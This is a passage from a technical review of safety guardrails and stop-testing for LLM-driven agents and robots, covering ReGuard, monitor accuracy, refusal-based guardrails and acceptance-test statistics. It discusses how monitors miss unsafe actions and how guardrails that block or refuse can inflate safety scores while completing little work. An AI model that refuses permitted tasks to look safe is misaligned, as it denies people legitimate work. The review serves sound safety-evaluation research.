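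The model can choose from 128,256 tokens, nearly all of which would be nonsensical answers. To rule these out, Pandya and colleagues allow only the smallest set of tokens that together hold 90% of the original model's probability. The usual method, a penalty for departing from the original model, would distort Q, whose sign has to separate safe from unsafe. However, under the 90% rule, if the original model gives "straight" a probability of 95%, that is the only allowed answer, and the fallback policy cannot steer away. The problem would presumably be worse with a larger and more confident model.

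### Blending safety with ordinary language

In a third test, ReGuard advises a driver in full sentences. Always choosing the safest token can produce gibberish there, so ReGuard draws each token at random, with probabilities that combine the two models:

P(token) ∝ exp[ (Q_base + β Q_safety) / T ]

Q_base is the original model's logit, Q_safety is the learned safety value, and the temperature T sets how random the choice is. The weight β is 38, because the original logits are typically 20 to 30 while the safety values are only about 0.5 to 1.

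For example, suppose the original model gives "maybe" a logit of 25 and "urgently" 24, so "maybe" is 2.7 times as likely. If their safety values are 0.05 and 0.10, the combined scores at T = 1 are 26.9 and 27.8, and "urgently" becomes about 2.5 times as likely. If β were zero, ReGuard would write exactly as the original model does. The driving and shopping tests do not use blending.

### Results on the track

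The first comparison had each model choose every steering action itself.

| Model choosing the actions | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged policy | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Policy trained to copy the privileged policy | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Policy trained on a language model's judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 (minimal thinking) | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
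| GPT-4o-mini | 23.4% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 22.8% | 76.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 22.3% | 72.5% |

The privileged policy receives the car's exact position and heading instead of text, so it serves as an upper bound. Most of its failures are probably runs that began too close to an obstacle. ReGuard's success rate is within 8 percentage points of the privileged policy's and about twice GPT-5's.

The comparison with the large models is somewhat unfair, because ReGuard trained on this track for 66 hours and the large models did not train on it. They also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models might do much better.

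The two other trained policies make a better comparison, since they started from the same small model. Training rewarded one for matching the privileged policy's choices and the other for choices that a language model judged safe. The first did much better, which suggests that the language model could not predict which turns would end in a crash. ReGuard did nearly as well as the first without an expert to copy, because the simulator's distances were enough to train it.

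### The shopping and advice tests

The shopping agent has to bring a cart of up to ten items under $50 and can remove at most five before checkout. If it removes too many cheap items, it can no longer meet the budget. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o. The original small model succeeded with five, and a difference of two carts could easily be chance.

The task is also simple, because always removing the most expensive item would work for every cart that can be saved. A real shopping agent could decline to pay, so this test provides little evidence that refusing is dangerous.

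In the advice test, another language model played the driver. Pandya and colleagues gave ReGuard the correct steering choice, so ReGuard only had to persuade the driver to follow it. With a cooperative driver, ReGuard raised the success rate from the original model's 82.4% to 84.9%. With a driver that did the opposite of the advice unless it sounded urgent, the rate rose from 42.9% to 53.3%. But nothing in the training penalises false urgency, and a real driver might learn to ignore a system that always sounds alarmed.

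### Why the guardrail that only stops looked safest

The most useful experiment for robot stopping used the guardrails to protect other agents. Three language models of increasing size drove the car, and a guardrail intervened only when its monitor predicted trouble. The same ReGuard protected all three models.

For comparison, Pandya and colleagues trained a monitor modelled on LlamaGuard, a classifier for unsafe text. The monitor learned from 200,000 examples to predict whether the next action would cause an immediate failure. It had no recovery policy, so the simulation ended whenever it refused an action.

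This guardrail had the lowest failure rate, but only because its runs ended just before the crash, when a real car would have carried on into the obstacle. Its success rate was no higher than without a guardrail, whereas ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three agents. A developer testing a robot arm would undercount failures in the same way by ending each run at the refusal, while the glass is still in the air.

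Guardrails for software agents can produce equally misleading scores. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a guardrail that blocks an agent's actions based on their predicted consequences. With one agent, it raised the safety score from 76.8 to 85.1 out of 100. When they gave the guardrail the opposite of each prediction, the safety score rose further, to 90.1, but the task-completion score fell from 82.4 to 13.7. An agent that does very little breaks few rules. That is acceptable for office software, but inaction can be dangerous when a robot is holding something heavy.

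Pandya and colleagues then added a recovery policy to the monitor that looks one step ahead. The success rate hardly improved, even with the policy that had reached the goal in 81.9% of runs on its own.

The geometry of the track shows why. In the distances that the models receive, each obstacle has a radius of 10 metres, and the car's turning radius is 12 metres. A car heading for the middle of an obstacle must therefore start turning at least this far from its edge:

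√((12 + 10)² − 12²) − 10 ≈ 8.4 metres

The car covers 5 metres per step. Suppose it is 12 metres from the edge and the agent keeps proposing to drive straight. The monitor approves the next two steps, to 7 metres and then to 2, because neither causes a collision. It rejects the third, but the last chance to turn was at 12 metres, so by then even a perfect driver would crash.

### Whether the two parts have to train together

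Pandya and colleagues attribute ReGuard's success to training the monitor and the fallback policy together, so that the monitor intervenes while the fallback still has time to work. Their experiment supports a weaker conclusion, because the monitor that failed was trained separately but also looked only one step ahead. The short horizon alone could explain the result, and they did not test a separately trained monitor with a long horizon.

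Other work suggests that separate training can succeed. PRISM, the humanoid monitor, is trained after the fallback policy is finished, using simulated stops that run to completion. The monitor's ability to predict what this particular fallback policy can still achieve probably matters more than the order in which the two are trained.

ReGuard does this imperfectly. Pandya and colleagues compared the monitor's decisions with what happened when ReGuard's own fallback took over after the proposed action. The monitor approved 99% of the actions after which the fallback kept the car safe, but rejected only 56% of those after which the fallback failed. If the fallback would fail after 200 of 1,000 proposed actions, the monitor would approve 88 of those and 792 of the others, so one approval in ten would be a mistake.

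The monitor was much better at recognising what an ideal driver could do. It agreed almost perfectly with the privileged monitor, and rejected only 1% of the actions from which the best recovery policy could have kept the car safe. ReGuard therefore learned something close to the reach-avoid set, but a developer would want it to learn the stoppability of the fallback policy that will actually run. The monitor and the fallback policy did not match, even though both were learned from one value.

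### Detecting danger without knowing what to do

A learned value may be accurate enough to recognise danger but not to choose a way out. Bolla (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, found this problem in simulated robot arms. He sampled 16 action chunks from a VLA at each decision and trained networks, called critics, to predict which would break a safety rule, for example by knocking an object or tilting a carried one.

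Across all situations, the best critic ranked a dangerous case above a safe one 86% of the time. But a critic that never received the proposed action did just as well, so these scores mostly reflect how dangerous the situation is. When the critics compared actions within one situation, they were right only 55 to 56% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

The car may have been an easier case, because left, straight and right lead to very different places, whereas 16 samples from the same VLA can differ by millimetres. Bolla's critics also had few training examples that included both safe and unsafe actions. Even so, an engineer should test separately whether a guardrail detects danger and whether it picks the right response.

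A more basic limit of choosing among the task policy's own proposals is that they may all be unsafe. In one group of tasks, 43% of the cases where the VLA's first choice was unsafe had no safe action among 64 samples. Bolla's full system therefore also tried two fixed motions, lifting the arm straight up and lifting it away from the nearest object. It predicted the results with an exact copy of the simulator.

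Using these two motions alone, without searching the other samples, gave a safety rate within 0.8 percentage points of the full system in one group of tasks and within 3.5 in another. A short list of clearly different responses may therefore be better than a large set of similar ones. However, the predictions took 5 to 8 seconds whenever the first choice looked unsafe, but the arm needed a decision every quarter of a second.

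### Changing the safety rule

ReGuard's failure set is fixed during training. AnySafe avoids this limit by using a photograph to specify the unwanted outcome. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) trains one monitor and fallback policy that receive the rule in words instead, such as "avoid the wine bottle".

In a simulated task of placing a block, the camera-based filter reduced collisions with the forbidden objects from 76% of runs to 46%, but the success rate fell from 100% to 40%. Giving the filter the objects' exact positions left collisions at 46%, so poor vision was not the only problem. In another test, the arm hit a named object in 26% of runs when that object had appeared in training, and in 52% when it had not.

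The filter responds to the rule, since it let the arm touch objects much more often when the rule didn't mention them. But it handles only a few types of rule, such as avoiding an object. Training it on rules about spilling or toppling also requires a way to recognise those failures. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven vision-language models on this task, and the best recognised only 56% of failures.

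### Training without a simulator

ReGuard learns from simulated crashes, but many agents have no reliable simulator. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Baheri and Wei (2026) built a filter for software agents from logs of ordinary use. The filter flags actions that never appear in the logs if they could lead to harm. In a simulated file system, agents using the filter caused no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 episodes.

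The method depends on the assumption that halting always leads to a safe state, which is not true for a robot. Under that assumption, a filter that allows only halting is what the paper calls "safe and useless". For a robot, the risk of halting would be 1 minus the stoppability of the present state. Where the stoppability is 0.9, even a filter that only halts has a 10% risk of failure.

Many software guardrails also block an action and ask the agent for another. In Baheri and Wei's experiments, this raised one small model's success rate from 3% to 39%, because the agent went back to a step it had skipped. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) found much less benefit in customer-service tasks. Its guardrail intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions, but after an intervention the agents completed at most 21% of their tasks, and in some settings almost none.

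*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the guardrail explain how to revise the plan, which may make the second attempt better. But a moving robot arm, unlike a file, keeps moving while the language model revises the plan. The robot needs a fallback policy to control it until then, even if the model eventually finds a better plan.

### Adapting ReGuard to an arm that must come to rest

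The car reaches its target by crossing the end of the track at full speed. For an arm, the target would have to be the safe end state. The fallback policy would also have to start on any refusal, whatever the monitor predicts, and keep control until the arm is at rest.

*Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) points out that once a safety filter has pushed an arm off its path, the VLA may be in an unfamiliar state and fail to continue its task. A guardrail that keeps control after a refusal avoids this problem, because the VLA doesn't need to continue the task.

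A language model is too slow to issue 20 arm commands a second, but it could choose from a short list of options, as ReGuard does when it steers. The options might be to hold the glass, return it to the shelf, or set it down on the counter. Each option would start a separate trained policy. The developer would label interrupted states by simulating each policy from them, as PRISM does, and train the guardrail to predict how often each policy succeeds. Because the labels would come from the policies the robot will run, they should also reduce ReGuard's tendency to overrate its own recoveries.

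The guardrail should consider more than each option's chance of success. The developer could have it go through the options in the specification's order of preference and take the first whose estimated chance is above a threshold. Suppose the estimates are 0.97 for holding the glass, 0.93 for returning it to the shelf and 0.60 for putting it on the counter. With a threshold of 0.9 and the shelf ranked first, the arm would return the glass. If the guardrail chose the highest estimate, the arm would keep holding the glass and someone would have to collect it.

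The written description must also include the details that determine the outcome. "The arm is holding a glass above the counter" is true whether the grip is firm or slipping. Software could add the tilt, speed and gripper force to the text, much as the driving prompt lists distances. Alternatively, the guardrail could use a VLA's internal encoding of images and joint readings, as Tabbara and colleagues did.

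Finally, the guardrail has to permit moves that only begin to improve a bad situation. *SiLR* (2026) warns that a filter for software agents can deadlock a multi-step recovery if it approves only actions that end in a fully safe state. If a glass is already tilting over the power strip, the first movement to right it still leaves it in a dangerous position. If every option falls below the threshold, the guardrail should still choose the one with the best chance of recovery, because rejecting them all would leave the glass tilting.

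## Testing whether the robot stops safely

A fallback policy can work every time its developer tries it and still drop the glass when a stop comes at an awkward moment. An acceptance test, which a robot has to pass before anyone uses it, should therefore interrupt the robot at many moments that the developer did not pick by hand:

1. Run the task policy many times and record states from every phase: reaching, grasping, lifting, carrying, pouring and letting go. Use some for tuning and keep the rest for the final test.
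2. Bring the robot to each state and trigger the stop by the route it will use in service, such as the judge's refusal message.
3. Keep the run going well after the robot seems to have stopped, including a period with the motors off if the specification requires one.
4. Record whether the robot completed the refused task and whether it caused a physical incident, as a pair for each run.
5. Record whether the robot reached the safe end state, and how long it took.
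6. Run permitted tasks without a stop signal, and count the successes and the false stops.

The developer can choose the moments by time. *Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) cuts off camera images at 30%, 45% and 60% of the time each policy normally takes, so that the interruption comes at comparable points for fast and slow policies. But fixed percentages can miss a short phase, such as a two-second pour in a 30-second task. *CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026) instead ties changes to phases such as approach, contact, transport and placing. For a stop test, the developer could pick random moments within each phase.

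A simulator can load a saved state directly, but the restored state may not be exact. In the simulator that Pakdamansavoji used, restored states drifted by up to a centimetre, which could turn a firm grip into a loose one. He therefore replayed every action from the start of the run, and checked this method by replaying runs without changing anything. Of 293 such replays, 283 matched the original bit for bit.

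Test runs should be long enough to catch failures that develop slowly. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the simulation going for five seconds after the robot completes its task, long enough for an orange to roll off a plate. A weak grip can take longer to fail, and in one of SAFI's tasks many runs lost contact with the bowl only after 11 seconds. If the specification lets the arm hold a glass for ten minutes, some test runs should last that long.

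### Reading the outcomes together

Separate rates for completed tasks and incidents don't show whether the incidents happened in runs that completed the task. In the grocery tasks that Liu and colleagues tested, two unlearning methods had similar incident rates, 33.8% for RMU and 29.6% for gradient difference. With RMU, most incidents occurred in runs that also put the item in the basket, so many may have been ordinary releases. With gradient difference, every incident occurred in a run that left the task unfinished, which suggests that the robot really dropped the item.

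A run that ends with the task unfinished and no incident may still not be a good stop. When Liu and colleagues tested SAFI on a sabotaged model, no run completed the task or had an incident, but only 87.5% met their stricter definition of a hold. That definition also required the robot not to let go and to keep its hand within 3 centimetres of where it was at takeover.

Testers should time a stop until both the robot and its load are still. *CoEvolve* (2026) reports a single trace of two robots moving a payload. The software sent idle commands less than a millisecond after the stop trigger, but the payload moved 0.47 metres after the trigger.

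Measuring success on permitted tasks helps identify robots that look safe only because they do little. Of the four policies that Luo and colleagues tested with ordinary instructions, GR00T left the fewest hazards at the end of a task. But it completed only 11% of its tasks, so it may rarely have got as far as putting anything down.

### Defining an incident

The software that scores the runs needs a number for each kind of incident. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, set limits for scoring existing simulated tasks, drawing on safety standards and hardware limits. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Safety*, also count any contact between the robot and a listed object. Each definition can miss something:

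| Incident | Published definition | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | Over 10 cm below the height at takeover, unsupported for two recorded steps (Liu and colleagues) | A glass that falls 9 cm and breaks |
| Slip | 2 cm downward in the gripper (Fan and colleagues) | A grip that has loosened but not yet slipped |
| Tilt | Over 15° while the robot carries the object (Fan and colleagues) | A spill from a glass full to the brim |
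| Disturbed object | Moves over 5 cm or tilts over 45° (Liu and colleagues, sabotage test) | A nearby glass that tips 40° and spills |
| Contact force | Over 200 N (Fan and colleagues) | A pinched finger |
| Forbidden contact | Any touch of a listed object (Cui and colleagues) | Contact with anything not on the list |

The 15° limit happens to suit the glass in the earlier specification, which starts to spill at about 16°. A 45° limit would be too loose, because if that glass is 10 centimetres tall, it loses more than a quarter of its water before it tilts that far. The force limit of 200 N is for simulated scenes without people. It is roughly the weight of 20 kilograms, so a test for a home robot needs a much lower limit for contact with a person.

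Fan and colleagues scored the same runs again with different limits, and the share that counted as safe changed greatly:

| Limits | Safe runs, tabletop tasks | Safe runs, kitchen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Default (200 N, 5 mm displacement, 15° tilt) | 78.1% | 49.1% |
| Force limit halved to 100 N | 60.9% | 26.3% |
| Force limit raised to 500 N | 87.0% | 76.8% |
| All limits relaxed (500 N, 50 mm, 30° and twice the joint torque) | 94.9% | 81.8% |

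The number of force violations also depends on how long a force must last to count. When Fan and colleagues counted only forces that lasted two control steps (a tenth of a second), the number of violations in the tabletop tasks fell by 64%. Some brief peaks are artefacts of the simulator, but a real impact that short can still crack a glass.

Moderate changes to the limits usually had little effect on how the policies ranked, so these scores are more useful for comparing policies than for deciding whether one is safe enough. For a pass-or-fail test, the developer should base the limits on the object and the people nearby, and set them before the first run.

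The limits must also be achievable. In one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful run by every policy broke at least one limit. Either no policy was good enough or the limits did not suit the task. A developer can check which is true by having a person steer the robot through a stop from each phase. If the person cannot stay within the limits, the developer needs to change the limits or the moment of the stop.

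Finally, people should check a sample of the automatic scores. Luo and colleagues did this with 240 videos. Their software caught 98.8% of the violations people saw, and people agreed with 95.8% of the violations it reported. But a video may not show a brief contact, so agreement with people does not prove the scores are right.

### How many trials are enough

If each stop has a probability p of causing an incident, the chance that n independent stops all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with n clean trials, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

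p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 40 trials this gives 7.2%. A quick approximation is 3/n.

| Trials without an incident | Highest compatible incident rate |
|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without an incident. If one incident occurs, the developer needs about 4,740 trials in total, and if two occur, about 6,300. A developer who changes the policy after an incident has to start counting again, with new states, because the earlier trials tested a different policy.

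These figures assume independent trials, but repeated trials of a few tasks are not independent. Liu and colleagues recorded no incidents in SAFI's takeover tests, which had at most 880 runs across 11 tasks. If the runs were all independent, the incident rate would be below about 0.35%. That is a reasonable estimate for more stops in the same 11 tasks. For a new task, the effective sample size is closer to 11 than to 880, and 11 tasks without an incident are compatible with up to 24% of tasks being prone to incidents. The 24% figure also assumes that the tasks were chosen at random, but they were tasks on which a scripted hold had already worked.

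Statisticians estimate the loss with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if runs of the same task are no more alike than runs of different tasks, and 1 if they always end the same way. With m runs per task, n runs are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose ρ is 0.1. Then 3,000 runs spread over 10 tasks are worth only about 97 independent runs, and a clean result is compatible with an incident rate of 3%. The same 3,000 runs spread over 300 tasks are worth about 1,580, which lowers the limit to 0.2%. If there are no incidents, the developer can't calculate ρ from them, but could get a rough idea from how much a measurement such as peak tilt varies within and between tasks.

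Running a simulation twice from the same state with the same random seed may reproduce the first run exactly, which adds no information. Small changes in position help, but only to a limited extent. Jang and colleagues used 200 starting states, all from ten tasks in one kitchen layout. This works well for comparing instructions from the same state, but it can't show what a robot would do in another kitchen.

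### Changing the conditions

The developer should next repeat a sample of the stops with one condition changed at a time, and then with several changed at random. Five conditions matter for most robots:

- **Friction:** vary both the floor and the gripper's grip on the object. PRISM's monitor missed many more unsafe states when the simulated floor had more grip.
- **Payload:** use an empty glass, a full one and one heavier than any in training. Sun and colleagues did not vary payload, lighting or delay.
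- **Lighting and cameras:** dim the lights, add glare and block a camera, both before the task begins and during the stop.
- **Wording:** rephrase the forbidden instruction, and include permitted instructions that differ from it by a word or two, to find false stops.
- **Delay:** hold back the stop signal by up to the longest delay measured in service, and let the arm finish any actions it would normally finish.

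The timing of a change can affect the result. In Pakdamansavoji's tests of ten policies, a change in what the robot saw, such as a shifted camera, reduced success by 5.4 percentage points less when it came during the movement than when it was there from the start of the instruction. Timing had no clear effect for changes to the scene itself or to the robot. These policies were trying to finish a task, so the pattern may differ when a robot is trying to stop. Liu and colleagues tested SAFI with reworded instructions and warmer image colours, and it never completed a forbidden task, but those runs all began at the start of the task.

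In each condition, the developer should compare incident rates as well as success rates. When Cui and colleagues rearranged the objects in a simulated scene, the success rate of the VLA π0.5 barely changed, from 58.0% to 56.3%, but its collision rate rose from 2.7% to 6.3%. The rise could partly be chance, since each condition appears to have had at most a few hundred runs.

### Moving from simulation to hardware

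Simulated contact forces are approximate, so a robot that passes in simulation still has to pass on hardware. The first hardware tests can be run without real obstacles. Sun and colleagues ran their physical humanoid in an open space and used a headset to project the conveyor around it, while a simulator checked for collisions.

The next runs can be at low speed with dummy objects, such as a sealed plastic bottle that weighs as much as a full glass and a shelf made of foam. After that, the robot can carry an open plastic cup at normal speed. Weighing the cup before and after each stop measures the spill. The last runs use real glass. During all runs, people should stay behind a barrier beyond the arm's reach, and one of them should hold an emergency stop. A padded dummy hand with a force sensor can replace a person reaching into the shelf.

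Hardware trials are too slow to establish a very low incident rate. At 30 seconds each, 3,000 stops would take 25 hours, not counting the time to reach each state and reset the scene. A more realistic 60 stops, all clean, would still be compatible with an incident rate of 4.9%. Hardware trials are mainly useful for checking the simulator. The developer can record the state at each physical stop, simulate a stop from the same state and compare the results. If a stop succeeds in simulation but fails on the robot, the simulator's thousands of clean trials are no longer good evidence that the robot stops safely.

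Incidents on hardware may also be more common than expected. In a small trial with a low-cost SO-101 arm, Fan and colleagues found that 4 of 26 successful runs were unsafe, though people judged the runs from video and checked only two kinds of limit.

### What existing benchmarks measure

LIBERO-Safety covers 75 simulated tasks in five groups: grasping objects by a safe part, working beside a person, avoiding clutter, avoiding a hand that is holding something, and recognising dangerous instructions. In the first four groups, any violation ends the run as a failure, so the score doesn't cover what the robot does next, such as dropping what it holds. The best of the eight VLAs that Cui and colleagues tested, π0.5, succeeded in 35% to 89% of runs, depending on the group and difficulty.

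The fifth group in LIBERO-Safety tests refusal without moving a robot. A model receives a still image and an instruction and decides whether the action is safe, so LIBERO-Safety does not test stopping partway through a task. One of the two models tested refused 80% of openly malicious instructions but only 20% of those with a subtler danger.

SafeStage is newer and covers a longer period, with 97 tasks that have hazards before, during or after the robot's movement. With ordinary instructions, the four policies completed the task in 33.7% of runs, but did so safely in only 9.8%. Describing the specific hazard in the instruction reduced safe completions to 5.9%. Luo and colleagues did not stop the robot partway through any of these runs, and neither did Fan and colleagues, who scored complete runs of existing tasks.

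Other new benchmarks do interrupt the robot, but they test whether it can carry on. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) changes the scene partway through each of 8,000 runs and compares each run with an unchanged one that began with identical actions. Pakdamansavoji adds a third run, in which the change is present from the start of the instruction. His changes include a new goal but no order to stop. A developer could keep the three runs and replace the change with a refusal. Comparing refusals at the start with refusals mid-movement would then show how much harder it is to stop a robot that is already moving.

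### Tracing a failed stop to its cause

A robot might break a glass because the stop came too late or because the fallback policy was clumsy, and the developer can't tell which from the broken glass alone. To find out, the developer can return the simulator to a point before the failure and change one thing at a time, such as the timing of the stop or the policy that carries it out.

| Symptom | Likely fault | What to do next |
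|---|---|---|
| The same fallback policy succeeds if it starts half a second earlier | Late trigger | Find the delay between hazard, refusal and braking, and shorten it |
| Neither a script, a planner nor a person steering the robot can save the object | Late trigger | Slow the task policy, or require approval before this step |
| The robot reaches its target, but the object later slides, falls or overheats | Wrong end state | Tighten the target and lengthen the test run |
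| The fallback policy completes the refused task by putting the object down | Wrong end state | Remove the forbidden goal from the target |
| A person steering from the same state succeeds, but the fallback policy fails | Weak fallback | Add training runs that start from similar states |
| The arm drifts or the grip loosens during a hold | Weak fallback | Compare it with a scripted hold, and use the script if it is steadier |
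| The robot refuses at the start but finishes the task after a takeover | Unfamiliar state | Train on states from the middle of the task |
| Stops fail only with a new object, floor or light, while the monitor still predicts success | Unfamiliar state | Add the new condition to the training data for both the policy and the monitor |
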